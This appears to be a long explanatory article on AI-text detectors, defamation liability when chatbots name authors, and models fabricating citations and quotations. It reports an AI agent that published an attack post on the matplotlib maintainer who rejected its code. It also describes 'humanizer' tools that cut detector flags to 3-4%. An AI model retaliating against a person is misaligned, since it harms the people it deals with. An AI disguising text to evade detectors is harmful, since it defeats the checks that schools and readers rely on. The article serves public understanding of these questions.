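The share of flagged students who are innocent also depends on how common cheating is. If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, the detector would catch 97 of those 100. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, it would also flag about 50 honest students, a third of everyone flagged. At 1%, it would flag 99 honest students, just over half of everyone flagged.

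Students also submit many essays. If each essay carries an independent 0.5% risk, a student who hands in 40 honest essays over a degree has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag. At 0.01%, the chance is about 0.4%. The risks probably aren't independent, because a student whose style confuses a detector once may well confuse it again. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly, and a teacher could easily take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

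### Do detectors still penalise non-native writers?

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average the detectors flagged 61% as AI-written, but they made hardly any mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. This is probably because the detectors measured perplexity, or how surprising a text's word choices are to a language model. People with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words, as AI does.

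According to Epoch AI, GPTZero still uses perplexity, but Pangram doesn't. The human texts in Desai and colleagues' collection include 657 essays by English learners. If all of these were in the set used to measure false positives, as seems likely, Pangram flagged none of them and Carbon at most one. That is good evidence that the best systems no longer make the mistake that Liang and colleagues found. But Desai and colleagues don't report results for learners separately, and one collection can't represent every first language and level of English.

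Schools may also be using worse tools. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* cites an evaluation of 14 detectors with false positive rates from 5% to over 30%, depending on the tool and the type of text. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) raises a similar worry about autistic writers, but its experiment used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, so it provides little evidence about current ones. It also cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly. An accused student should therefore find out which tool and version the school used.

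Non-native writers now face another risk because many use AI to translate or correct their own writing. A detector may correctly detect that AI has changed the wording, but whether this use of AI is cheating depends on the rules.

### Who is guilty when AI edits a text?

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, studied this with 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Roughly half dated from 2013–2015, before ChatGPT, and the rest from 2023–2025. The team had Gemini 3 Flash either polish each abstract or write a new one from the article. They ran every version through GPTZero and Pangram 3.2, an older version than the one Desai and colleagues tested. Then they put the texts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors, and tested them again.

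| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 15% | 9% |
| 2013–2015 abstracts, polished by AI | 64% | 38% |
| 2023–2025 abstracts, polished by AI | 80% | 49% |
| New abstracts written by AI from 2023–2025 articles | 97% | 85% |
| All AI versions of 2023–2025 abstracts, after the humanizer | 3% | 4% |

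Karr and colleagues conclude that someone who openly polishes their own writing with AI is more likely to be punished than someone who has AI write everything and then disguises it. Suppose, in the example of 10,000 essays, that the rules allow polishing and 1,000 of the 9,000 honest students do it. If detectors flag their essays as often as they flagged the polished abstracts, that adds between about 380 and 800 innocent students to the list, far more than any false positive rate in the earlier table would add. If half of the 1,000 cheats used a humanizer that worked this well, the number caught would fall from 970 to about 500.

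The polishing in this study was heavier than a grammar check, though. Karr and colleagues told Gemini to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. They acknowledge that many universities might not allow that much help, and that published abstracts aren't student essays.

The flags on recent originals are also hard to interpret. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but 2% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues note that texts with long words and academic vocabulary tend to score higher, which could disadvantage writers in some fields. But the detectors flagged none of the older abstracts in any field, so theological prose alone doesn't seem to trigger them, and many of the recent flags may be correct.

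Desai and colleagues included 1,307 of Karr and colleagues' AI rewrites in their own test. They counted any human text that a model had edited, however lightly, as AI prose, so flagging a polished abstract was correct. Karr and colleagues treat the same flag as a risk of false accusation. In another collection that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edits changed a median of 2% of the words, or about 20 words in a 1,000-word essay. Desai and colleagues would count that essay as AI prose, but Pangram 4.1 may label it as human because it labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold. Because of this difference, Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on edited texts.

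A university that bans AI-written essays has to decide which of these definitions it means before a detector can help enforce the ban. Otherwise, the detector's maker in effect chooses the definition.

Most detectors also measure only the wording. A student who gets a thesis and outline from a chatbot and then writes the essay in their own words has arguably done less of the thinking than one who has AI correct the grammar. Desai and colleagues used 50 stories that people had written from a model's ideas. Pangram correctly labelled the prose of 96% of them as human, but the same result on an essay would clear the first student. When asked about the ideas, Fable 5.2 recognised 98% as coming from AI, Opus 5.5 64% and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. The sample was small and contained only short fiction, so the results don't show how well this would work on essays.

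### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

On 12 May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* published "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad and Tobago. The story had won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, worth £2,500. Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize* reports 7,806 entries.

Six days later Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies AI, posted that the story looked entirely AI-generated. According to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*, Mollick had run the story through Pangram on a hunch. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that Mollick's standing helped the theory spread quickly, and that similar suspicions were circulating on Reddit and X. Nazir denied using AI and said childhood memories had inspired the story. The foundation behind the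 prize said all entrants had to confirm they had written their work without AI assistance.

*Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written Nazir's story, and critics mocked the magazine for this. Nazir was cleared of misconduct, and the story later won the overall prize.

Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was not naive but "just a few months early". Their figures support this as a description of the technology. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest Claude model they tested from before the accusation, judged the prose correctly in 84% of the 860 documents, compared with 92% for Fable 5.2. (Fable's figure is lower than the 94% given earlier because this one counts every document equally.) Asking a current model is a reasonable first check, but it would be a poor investigation because the model has no evidence of how the author worked.

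Mollick's result was weaker evidence than "100%" suggests. Pangram's score is the share of a text that it classifies as AI, so 100% means that it classified the whole story as AI, not that the author is certainly guilty. People are also most likely to post striking results. If all 7,806 entries had been honest and someone had checked every one, a false positive rate of 0.01% would have produced about one false accusation on average, and a rate of 0.5% about 39.

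Nazir's clearance is one disputed case, so it can't be used to estimate Pangram's error rate either. It does mean that the people who repeated the accusation as fact didn't have enough evidence to do so. A writer who kept no drafts has little to support a denial.

### What a fair process needs

Karr and colleagues recommend that detectors, if used at all, be only one part of a wider review. They say reviewers should also look at drafts, revision histories and any AI use the writer has disclosed, and ask the writer to explain the work.

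Two American court cases suggest how much this other evidence matters. In *Harris v. Adams*, parents challenged a Massachusetts high school that had punished their son for using AI on a history project. Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism and AI checker, had flagged the work, but the school also had the revision history, which showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes on the document, while most classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that don't exist. In November 2024 a federal judge declined to order the school to change his grade while the case continued. In a later case, a New York state judge found that Adelphi University had no valid basis for disciplining a student over an essay that Turnitin had flagged as AI, and ordered the university to clear his record.

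The evidence in the Massachusetts case was strong because it didn't depend on writing style. A second detector adds much less, and asking the same chatbot again adds even less. In Karr and colleagues' study, before the texts were humanized, Pangram's and GPTZero's scores had a correlation of just over 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If an unusual style misleads one of them, it may well mislead the other.

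Each kind of further evidence has its own weaknesses:

- A revision history can show an essay growing over several days, but a student can also retype a chatbot's answer slowly. Someone who writes on paper or in a single sitting may have no history at all, and shouldn't be presumed guilty for that.
- A conversation about the essay tests whether the student understands it. Nervous students and those speaking a second language may do badly even when the work is their own, and a student who studied the AI's text carefully may do well.
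- Earlier work can show a change of style, but the teacher needs several pieces written under supervision.
- An invented reference is strong evidence that the student didn't read the source. It doesn't show who wrote the rest of the essay.

The accused student also needs to know what the accusation is. "This isn't your work" could mean copying, ghostwriting or AI use, and a student can't answer all three with the same evidence. The school should name the rule, hand over the detector's full report and explain what the score means. If the school relied on a chatbot, it should disclose the exact question and the complete answer. One advantage of a chatbot's answer over a bare score is that it can quote the passages it flagged, so the student can respond to them.

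Teachers should also check privacy law before they paste a student's essay into an outside service. Karr and colleagues mention the US student-records law, FERPA, and the European Union's GDPR. Privacy law matters even for an informal check that the teacher never intends to use as evidence.

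## Can naming the wrong author be defamation, and who is liable?

Naming the wrong author can be defamation if people would think less of someone for having written the text. The company behind the assistant could be liable, and so could a user who passes the name on. In the United States, the person named must also prove fault, which may be the hardest part of a case against an AI company. None of the AI rulings described below concerns a guess about who wrote a text, so how courts would treat one is uncertain.

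Correctly naming a text's author isn't defamation, because the statement is true. Writers whom an assistant unmasks have to rely on other laws, such as privacy law.

### What the person named has to prove

A defamation claim in Delaware has five elements, as Judge Adams wrote in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Other states word them differently but require much the same things.

| Element | What it means when an answer names an author |
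|---|---|
| Defamatory character | Having written this text would lower the person in other people's eyes |
| Publication | Someone other than the person named saw the answer |
| Reference to the claimant | Readers would know which person the name refers to |
| Understanding | A reader would see why it is discreditable to have written the text |
| Injury | The person lost work or standing or, in some states, suffered emotional distress |

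For most texts, a claim would fail on the first element. ChatGPT's mistake in attributing Piper's column about political television to Matthew Yglesias would not make anyone think less of him, but wrongly attributing a racist post to him would.

A text doesn't have to be shameful to defame someone wrongly named as its author. In *Ben-Oliel v. Press Publishing Co.* (1929), a newspaper printed an article about customs in Palestine under the name of a woman who was an expert on the subject but hadn't written it. The article contained mistakes that ordinary readers wouldn't notice, but New York's highest court let her sue because other experts would think her ignorant. In *Clevenger v. Baker, Voorhis & Co.* (1960), a lawyer had stopped editing a legal handbook, but the publisher kept his name on a later edition, which he said was full of errors. The same court held that a jury could find that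 readers would blame him for the errors.

By the same reasoning, attributing a careless paper to a respected scientist could be defamatory even if only other scientists would notice its flaws. But both publishers had put the name on the work itself, stating plainly who was responsible. A chatbot gives a name in reply to a question, often with some doubt, and a court might treat that differently.

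Some of the most damaging false attributions of authorship may not be defamatory. In the English case *Byrne v Deane* (1937), someone had told the police about illegal gambling machines at a golf club, and a verse on the club's noticeboard seemed to blame a member called Byrne. The Court of Appeal ruled against Byrne because right-thinking people don't think less of someone for reporting a crime. For the same reason, an employee who loses their job after being wrongly named as the author of an honest safety complaint could fail in a defamation case.

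Publication is easier to establish. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a response to a single user may be enough if the court treats the AI company as the speaker. Someone who asks an assistant about their own writing and gets the wrong name has no claim if nobody else sees the answer. In England the claimant must also show serious harm to their reputation. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) thinks this would be difficult if the only reader didn't believe the answer. It would be easier if the only reader was the claimant's employer and acted on the answer.

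A name may also fit several people. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) mentions an earlier suit, *Battle v. Microsoft*, over an AI answer that merged documents about two people with similar names. If an assistant attributes a post to "David Jones, a teacher in Leeds", any teacher in Leeds with that name could have a claim, but he would have to show that readers thought the answer referred to him.

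Finally, the statement has to be false. American claimants normally have to prove that they did not write the anonymous text. The website's account records might prove this, but the claimant's denial alone probably won't. In England the defendant has to prove that the statement is true, and a similar writing style would rarely be enough.

### Does "probably" make a difference?

In US law, an opinion can be libel if it implies something that could be proved false. The Supreme Court established this in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a case about a newspaper column which implied that a school wrestling coach had lied under oath. The Court reasoned that someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that they know facts that support this, and that adding "in my opinion" doesn't remove the implication.

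Who wrote a text is a question of fact, so "I think X wrote this" is much closer to the Jones example than to "I think this is badly written". McMahon's ruling on Foster's article about Hatfill, in the case that later settled, is consistent with this.

American courts protect an opinion if the speaker gives all the facts behind it and those facts are true, because readers can then judge the conclusion for themselves. Suppose a critic writes that he suspects X of writing an unsigned review, and that his only reasons are that it uses "whilst" four times and mentions a small town where X once lived. If both facts are correct, the critic has a good defence, even if his reasoning is weak.

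An assistant's list of clues looks similar but may not get the same protection. Some of the clues may be false, like Claude's claim about effective altruists and a 1942 comedy. The list may also leave out the real basis for the name, which may be something in the model's weights. A user who knows the model was trained on a huge amount of text may reasonably suppose that it recognised X from evidence that isn't on the list. No court has decided whether an explanation generated by a model counts as full disclosure of its grounds.

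English courts distinguish between degrees of accusation. In *Chase v News Group Newspapers* (2002), the Court of Appeal described what lawyers now call the Chase levels:

1. The claimant is guilty of the conduct.
2. There are reasonable grounds to suspect the claimant.
3. There are grounds to investigate whether the claimant is responsible.

Applied to a text that would disgrace its author, the three usual kinds of answer might come out as follows.

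| Answer | Likely meaning in England | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|---|
| "X wrote this" | Level 1 | A statement of fact |
| "Probably X" | Level 2, or level 1 if the reasons are emphatic | Often still implies a fact, with a better defence if the stated reasons are true and complete |
| "The style resembles X's" | Level 3, or not defamatory | Perhaps only a comparison, unless the context implies that X is the author |

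Context could easily move an answer up a level. A user who asks "who wrote this?" will probably take "the style resembles X's" as an answer to that question, especially if X is the only name given. The same words would not be an accusation in an essay comparing two novelists.

In England the level also determines what the defendant has to prove. To defend "probably X" as true at level 2, an AI company would need to show reasonable grounds for suspecting X, normally based on something X did. Other people's suspicions wouldn't count. A rare misspelling that appears in both the post and X's blog might help, but a habit that thousands of people share wouldn't.

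England also has a defence of honest opinion, which fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion. It's hard to see how that test would apply to a company whose employees have never read the text or heard of X.

A general warning that the assistant makes mistakes is even weaker than "probably", because it applies equally to every name. Walters, whose case against OpenAI comes next, compared the company to a gossip who starts by saying the story may not be true. In his brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he objected to letting "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" prevent liability.

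### What courts have decided about AI output

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, had counted nine American libel claims over AI output by June 2026, according to Reason. The table covers four of them and a German case.

| Case | What the AI output said | Result so far | Not decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia, May 2025 | A radio host stood accused of embezzlement | OpenAI won without a trial | What happens if the reader believes the output |
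| *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, Minnesota | A solar company faced a lawsuit from the state's attorney general | A federal court sent the case back to state court | Whether the output was libel |
| Two publishers against Google, Munich, 2026 | The publishers ran scams and subscription traps | Temporary injunction, which Google planned to appeal | The final outcome |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware, July 2026 | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Google failed to get the case dismissed | Whether Google was at fault and what its disclaimers are worth |
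| *Keene v. Google*, Illinois, September 2026 | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | Most of the claim can proceed | Whether users saw a disclaimer |

None of these rulings awarded damages. Starbuck also sued Meta in 2025 over its AI's statements about him, but they settled before any court ruled on the claim.

Mark Walters's case began when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT made up an allegation that Walters had embezzled money from the foundation. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. The judge held that a reader in Riehl's position couldn't reasonably have understood the allegation that way.

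That position was unusual. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link he provided and had no information from the period when the lawsuit began. Riehl had also seen ChatGPT invent things before, and he had a copy of the real complaint. Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

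The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI was at fault. Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he hadn't first asked OpenAI for a retraction. Any one of these three grounds would have been enough for OpenAI to win, so the case gives little guidance on how a court would rule if a reader believed the answer and acted on it.

Riehl could check ChatGPT's answer against a document that contradicted it. Someone asking who wrote an anonymous post usually can't do this, because the post doesn't name its author. The argument that a sensible user would verify the output is therefore weaker for authorship guesses than in *Walters*. A specific warning next to the guess, such as that the model has no samples of X's writing, would help the company more than a general warning.

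Jimmy Keene's case involved AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and then helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that people who searched for his net worth allegedly read that he was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that contained neither claim.

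Google argued that users could follow the link and find the mistake. Judge Durkin answered that many wouldn't, because they had no reason to doubt the summary, and that a citation makes a statement look better supported. He distinguished *Walters* because Riehl had asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work and had seen many signs of error, while someone typing a name into Google is looking for facts. According to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*, the court in Munich also rejected the argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check its sources.

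A request to name an author could resemble either American case. If someone searches "who wrote the anonymous letter to the council" and reads a name at the top of the results, the situation is closer to *Keene*. If they paste the letter into a chatbot that has already warned them it is guessing, the company would have a better chance of relying on *Walters*.

Tedone expects the reasoning in *Walters* to become harder to defend as people rely on AI more. Better accuracy also makes it more reasonable to believe the output. Fable 5.2's more confident guesses, for example, were mostly right in Desai and colleagues' test. A company could hardly advertise that record and then argue that no reasonable person would believe the model when it names an author. But the record would also help the company show that it had taken care to avoid mistakes.

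An AI summary can also defame someone by exaggerating a real accusation. Sergii Grybniak's lawsuits against Google and xAI, two of the nine that Volokh counted, concern this kind of error. US regulators had accused Grybniak of fraud, but the court ruled against him only for failing to register a securities offering. According to Grybniak, Gemini and Grok both said that a court had found him responsible for fraud or deception. An assistant with web search could make the same mistake about authorship if it told users that X wrote a post when a newspaper had reported only that a school was looking into whether X wrote it.

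### When is a company at fault?

In the US, public officials and public figures have to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They don't have to prove spite. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care. In England, claimants generally don't have to prove fault.

Models often name well-known writers by mistake. These writers may count as public figures, at least on the subjects they are known for, and would then also face the harder test. An obscure person would face an easier test, but a wrong answer about them may reach only one reader.

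The judge in *Walters* found neither kind of fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. The judge replied that this argument would make a company liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable company would take. He also didn't challenge testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI mostly sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it.

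Someone wrongly named as an author could offer better evidence that a company failed to take a precaution. Fable 5.2 gave far fewer wrong names when Desai and colleagues stopped demanding a guess. If a company's own settings pushed its assistant to name someone every time, an expert could cite this result to argue that a reasonable company would have let it decline. The same result would help a company whose assistant already declined when unsure.

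Actual malice is harder to show, because employees usually don't know about individual answers. In *Starbuck*, the activist Robby Starbuck relies mainly on warnings he gave Google. He posted on X in 2023 and in February 2024 about false statements by its Bard chatbot. A Google employee tried to help him, then wrote that she had failed and was resigning. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over date from 14 August or later.

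Adams held that this could be evidence of actual malice. Neither side had given the court the letters, but she considered it possible that they identified the same false statements and reached people who could have stopped them. At this stage Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is possible. Starbuck will eventually have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the people responsible for the output acted with actual malice.

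The lawsuit also cites the output of Google's AI as evidence against the company. Starbuck alleges that the AI produced output stating that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him and was deliberately biased against people Google's executives disagree with. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system that he says constantly lies about him. Adams answered that the statements could be true and left the matter for later. They should count for very little at trial unless Google's records support them, because a chatbot can make up such statements as easily as it makes up criminal convictions.

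Keene's case shows that a company might fix one false statement and then make another. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he complained three times in 2025 and Google apologised. His amended complaint of 14 October 2026 alleges that an AI Overview repeated the life sentence claim in June 2026, and that others called him a "drug/gun dealer" in July and a former "kingpin" in September. Bot Mutiny also reports that the court treats him as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. His complaint asks for at least $2.5 million on its first page and apparently $250 million later. His claims are still allegations, and Google hadn't responded in the court record that Bot Mutiny reviewed.

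Complaints about authorship would be less conclusive. Google could check whether Keene was in prison, but an AI company usually can't check whether someone who denies writing an anonymous post is telling the truth, and the real author might send the same denial. A denial alone may therefore not show that the company knew its answer was false. If the person also supplies proof, such as a statement from the website, and the assistant keeps naming them, a court would have much better grounds for finding actual malice. The company could also stop the assistant from giving the name without deciding who is right, as Microsoft did for Martin Bernklau.

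A claimant who wants an AI to stop giving the answer may do better in Germany, where courts can order this without proof of fault. Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, explains that Google's AI confused two Munich publishers with dishonest companies and made connections that weren't in any of the pages it linked to. The publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, and the court found Google's response inadequate. If Google breaks the court's injunction, it faces fines of up to about $285,000. Security Management reports that the court also denied the AI's statements free-speech protection because an algorithm produced them.

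### Who published the name?

A newspaper that prints a libel is clearly its publisher. With a chatbot, Benesch asks whether the publisher is the company, the user who typed the question, or nobody. The Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own content. In *Starbuck*, Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't have to decide the point. Tedone calls it one of the most difficult questions an English court will have to answer.

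American internet companies usually rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a forum is not liable for a user's libellous post. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. If an assistant infers that X wrote an anonymous post, nobody else provided that accusation. Google didn't use Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck.

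An advertising case, *Bouck v. Meta*, supports this view. People sued over scam adverts on Meta's platforms, and Baran, Kim and Halberstadter explain that the court found it plausible that adverts produced by Meta's AI tools were Meta's own creation when the algorithm had chosen the text or images. But Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) warns that this early ruling assumed the allegations were true and doesn't bind other courts. If an assistant accurately quotes a blog post accusing X, the quotation might still be protected, but the assistant's own conclusion that the blogger is right would be a separate statement.

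A user who repeats the name is separately responsible for doing so. In ordinary libel law, writing "the chatbot says X wrote it" accuses X in much the same way as writing "X wrote it". English lawyers call this the repetition rule. Benesch asks whether Riehl might have been liable if he had published ChatGPT's claim about Walters without checking it. Riehl probably could have been, particularly since he had reason to know it was unreliable.

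Section 230 complicates this because it protects users as well as websites. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article online. A user who posts an unedited screenshot of an AI answer could claim the same protection by arguing that the AI company provided the information. The plaintiff would reply that the user helped create it by asking the question, especially if the user had suggested X's name. Section 230 doesn't protect someone who writes the accusation in their own words.

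### A racist post and a named teacher

Suppose an anonymous account on a town's forum posts a racist message about immigrant children. A parent pastes it into an assistant and asks who wrote it. The assistant answers that it was probably Ellen Marsh, a history teacher at the local school. It states 70% confidence and cites her published articles on the town's history and her use of "whilst" as evidence. Marsh didn't write the post. The parent emails the answer to the head teacher, then writes "It was Ellen Marsh" in a group chat of 400 parents. The school suspends her without pay.

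Marsh could easily prove several elements of an American defamation claim against the AI company. Most people would think less of a teacher who wrote the message, the answer identified Marsh by name and job, and the parent read it. The company would argue that "probably" and "70%" made the answer an opinion with disclosed grounds. Marsh would reply that two weak clues can't explain 70% confidence, so a reader would assume the model had other evidence. No court has ruled on a percentage like this one.

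Her lost pay is an injury, but it resulted from the parent's email. The company might still be responsible, because courts can hold an original publisher liable for repetition it should have expected. Someone who learns the name of a teacher who apparently wrote a racist post is quite likely to tell the school.

Proving fault would be Marsh's main obstacle. American courts disagree about whether public-school teachers are public officials. If she is one, she would have to prove actual malice, and she almost certainly couldn't do so for the first answer, because nobody at the company knew about it. If she is a private figure, she could try to prove negligence by showing that the company knew its assistant often named the wrong people and hadn't let it decline to answer.

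Her case would be stronger if she sent the company proof from the forum that someone else owned the account, and the assistant gave her name to another parent after that. But the forum might refuse to provide the proof without a court order, and the order could expose the real author. The proof would also come too late to show that the company was at fault for the answer that led to her suspension.

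In England, Marsh wouldn't have to prove fault, and her suspension would be good evidence of serious harm. If the court treated the company as the publisher and read the answer as a level 2 accusation, the company would have to show reasonable grounds for suspecting her. Her interest in local history and her use of "whilst" probably fit many other people in the town.

In both countries, the law gives some protection to people who report a concern in good faith to someone with a proper interest in it, so the parent's email to the head teacher may be protected. The group message probably isn't. It reached 400 people, most of whom had no role in dealing with the complaint, and it left out "probably", the 70% and both clues. Marsh has a stronger claim over that message than against the AI company, but the parent is much less likely to be able to compensate her for a lost career.

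## What if a model credits a real person with words they never wrote?

A language model can also make up a text and credit it to a real person. This often doesn't harm the person's reputation, and an invented study may even make a scholar look more productive. In such cases, defamation law doesn't help someone who doesn't want their name on the text.

### Scholars credited with papers that don't exist

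A 2025 conference paper on computing education cited "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study" as a 2020 study by Andrew Luxton-Reilly. No such study exists, but Luxton-Reilly is a real researcher in the field and a co-author of *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026), the audit that reproduces the reference. The conference paper also credited a real 2023 article on programming with an AI assistant to three people who hadn't written it. One of their names looks like a garbled version of a well-known researcher's.

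Denny and colleagues counted a reference as invented only if it contained provably false details and repeated manual searches found no matching publication. By this standard, papers at the field's main symposium contained 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. The true numbers are probably higher, because the team followed up references that matched nothing in the publisher's database only if they seemed to cite a computing-education venue.

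Other fields have the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-research conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from the latest conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that the company GPTZero found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises Topaz and colleagues' *Lancet* study of about 2.5 million biomedical papers.

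| Papers | Share with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| Biomedical, 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| Biomedical, 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Biomedical, early 2026 | 1 in 277 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | about 1 in 91 |
| Computing-education symposium, 2026 | about 1 in 43 |

The three audits used different checks, so the table can't show which field is worst. The tenfold rise in biomedicine is more informative because one team measured it throughout.

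*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 146,932 invented references appeared in four large collections of papers in 2025 alone. The researchers got this figure by comparing the share of references that match no known publication before and after language models came into wide use. This method estimates a total but doesn't show which references are invented. The false credit went disproportionately to men and to scholars who were already prominent.

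If a model invents a medical paper and credits it to a real doctor, the doctor can appear to support a treatment that nobody has tested. Readers who trust that doctor have no reason to doubt it, and later authors may copy the reference without looking for the paper. The doctor may never find out, because few people check for citations to papers they didn't write.

### How often do models invent or misplace credit?

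The audits count only the errors that authors, reviewers and editors all missed. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, measured how often models make such errors. Ten models supplied references in four fields, and a program looked them up in three scholarly databases. The share it classed as fabricated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the ten are small, cheap models, and the test didn't depend on web search, so these rates don't apply to the best assistants of late 2026.

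Every model also invented a larger share of references when asked for recent ones than for foundational ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. None produced formal references when a prompt raised the same topics without requesting any. Naser also describes an earlier test in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar disorders. Users looking for papers on an obscure subject are therefore more likely to get false ones.

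In a check of 75 references that Naser's program had classed as fabricated, 8 turned out to be real papers. The program could also accept a reference to a real paper with every author's name wrong. It scored each reference out of 100, giving 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and accepted any that scored at least 80, so the right title and year were enough.

Agreement between models was a better filter. When at least three models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. This probably works best for famous papers, which many models can cite correctly, and helps least with the obscure ones that users most need to check.

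Models also have trouble attributing real quotations. In the quotation test by Berman and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author only about 21–27% of the time with their reasoning mode switched off. The other answers included wrong names, which credit someone with words they never wrote, and answers with no name, which can still deprive the real author of credit. Even when the prompt named the right author, GPT-5.1 omitted the name from some summaries, including 12% of those for quotations by Asian authors and 4% of those for quotations by white authors.

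Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, distinguished wrong names from answers that gave no author. They split ten popular classic books into passages of about 400 words and asked three open models who wrote each one. They then checked up to 162 answers per book by hand. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Right author | Wrong author | No author named |
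|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 42% | 27% | 31% |
| Gemma-7B | 32% | 32% | 36% |

The researchers propose a measure called the Simple Hallucination Index:

$$\text{SHI}=\frac{o}{o+u}\left(1-\frac{c}{t}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the number of correct answers, $o$ the number of wrong names, $u$ the number of answers without a name, and $t$ the total. Every answer falls into one of the first three groups, so $o+u=t-c$ and the index reduces to $o/t$, the share of all passages that got a wrong name.

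The index shows why accuracy alone can be misleading. On *The Adventures of Ferdinand Count Fathom*, a lesser-known novel by Tobias Smollett, Mixtral correctly attributed 23 passages and Gemma none. But Mixtral gave a wrong name for 134 passages and Gemma for 41, because Gemma usually named nobody. Gemma was therefore safer for writers who might get false credit, even though it was less accurate. All three models are now very old, and they misattributed real passages rather than inventing new ones, so the test can't show how often current models fabricate.

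### The quotations Scott Shambaugh never gave

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected code from an AI agent, which then published a post attacking him. The technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute in an article that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that AI had made up.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that Ars Technica admitted using AI to generate the quotations and that the reporter, who covers AI, apologised and took responsibility. The site had withdrawn the article with a notice that it "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh asked for a more specific explanation, because readers might think the article was wrong about the attack itself.

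The agent's post and the article harmed him in different ways. Readers could recognise the post as an attack and discount it. An invented quotation is more believable because readers take quotation marks to mean that the person said those words. Even if the quotation is polite, readers who disagree with it will blame the person quoted.

Shambaugh considers the correction an example of the system working. The article had a named reporter and a publisher with a reputation to protect, and more than 1,300 comments appeared under the site's statement. But the agent's owner was still unknown when he wrote. He also had unusual advantages, including the technical knowledge to recognise the agent as an AI and the time to publish his own account the same day. He expects that "the next thousand people won't be ready."

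### How recognising a name can lead to a false answer

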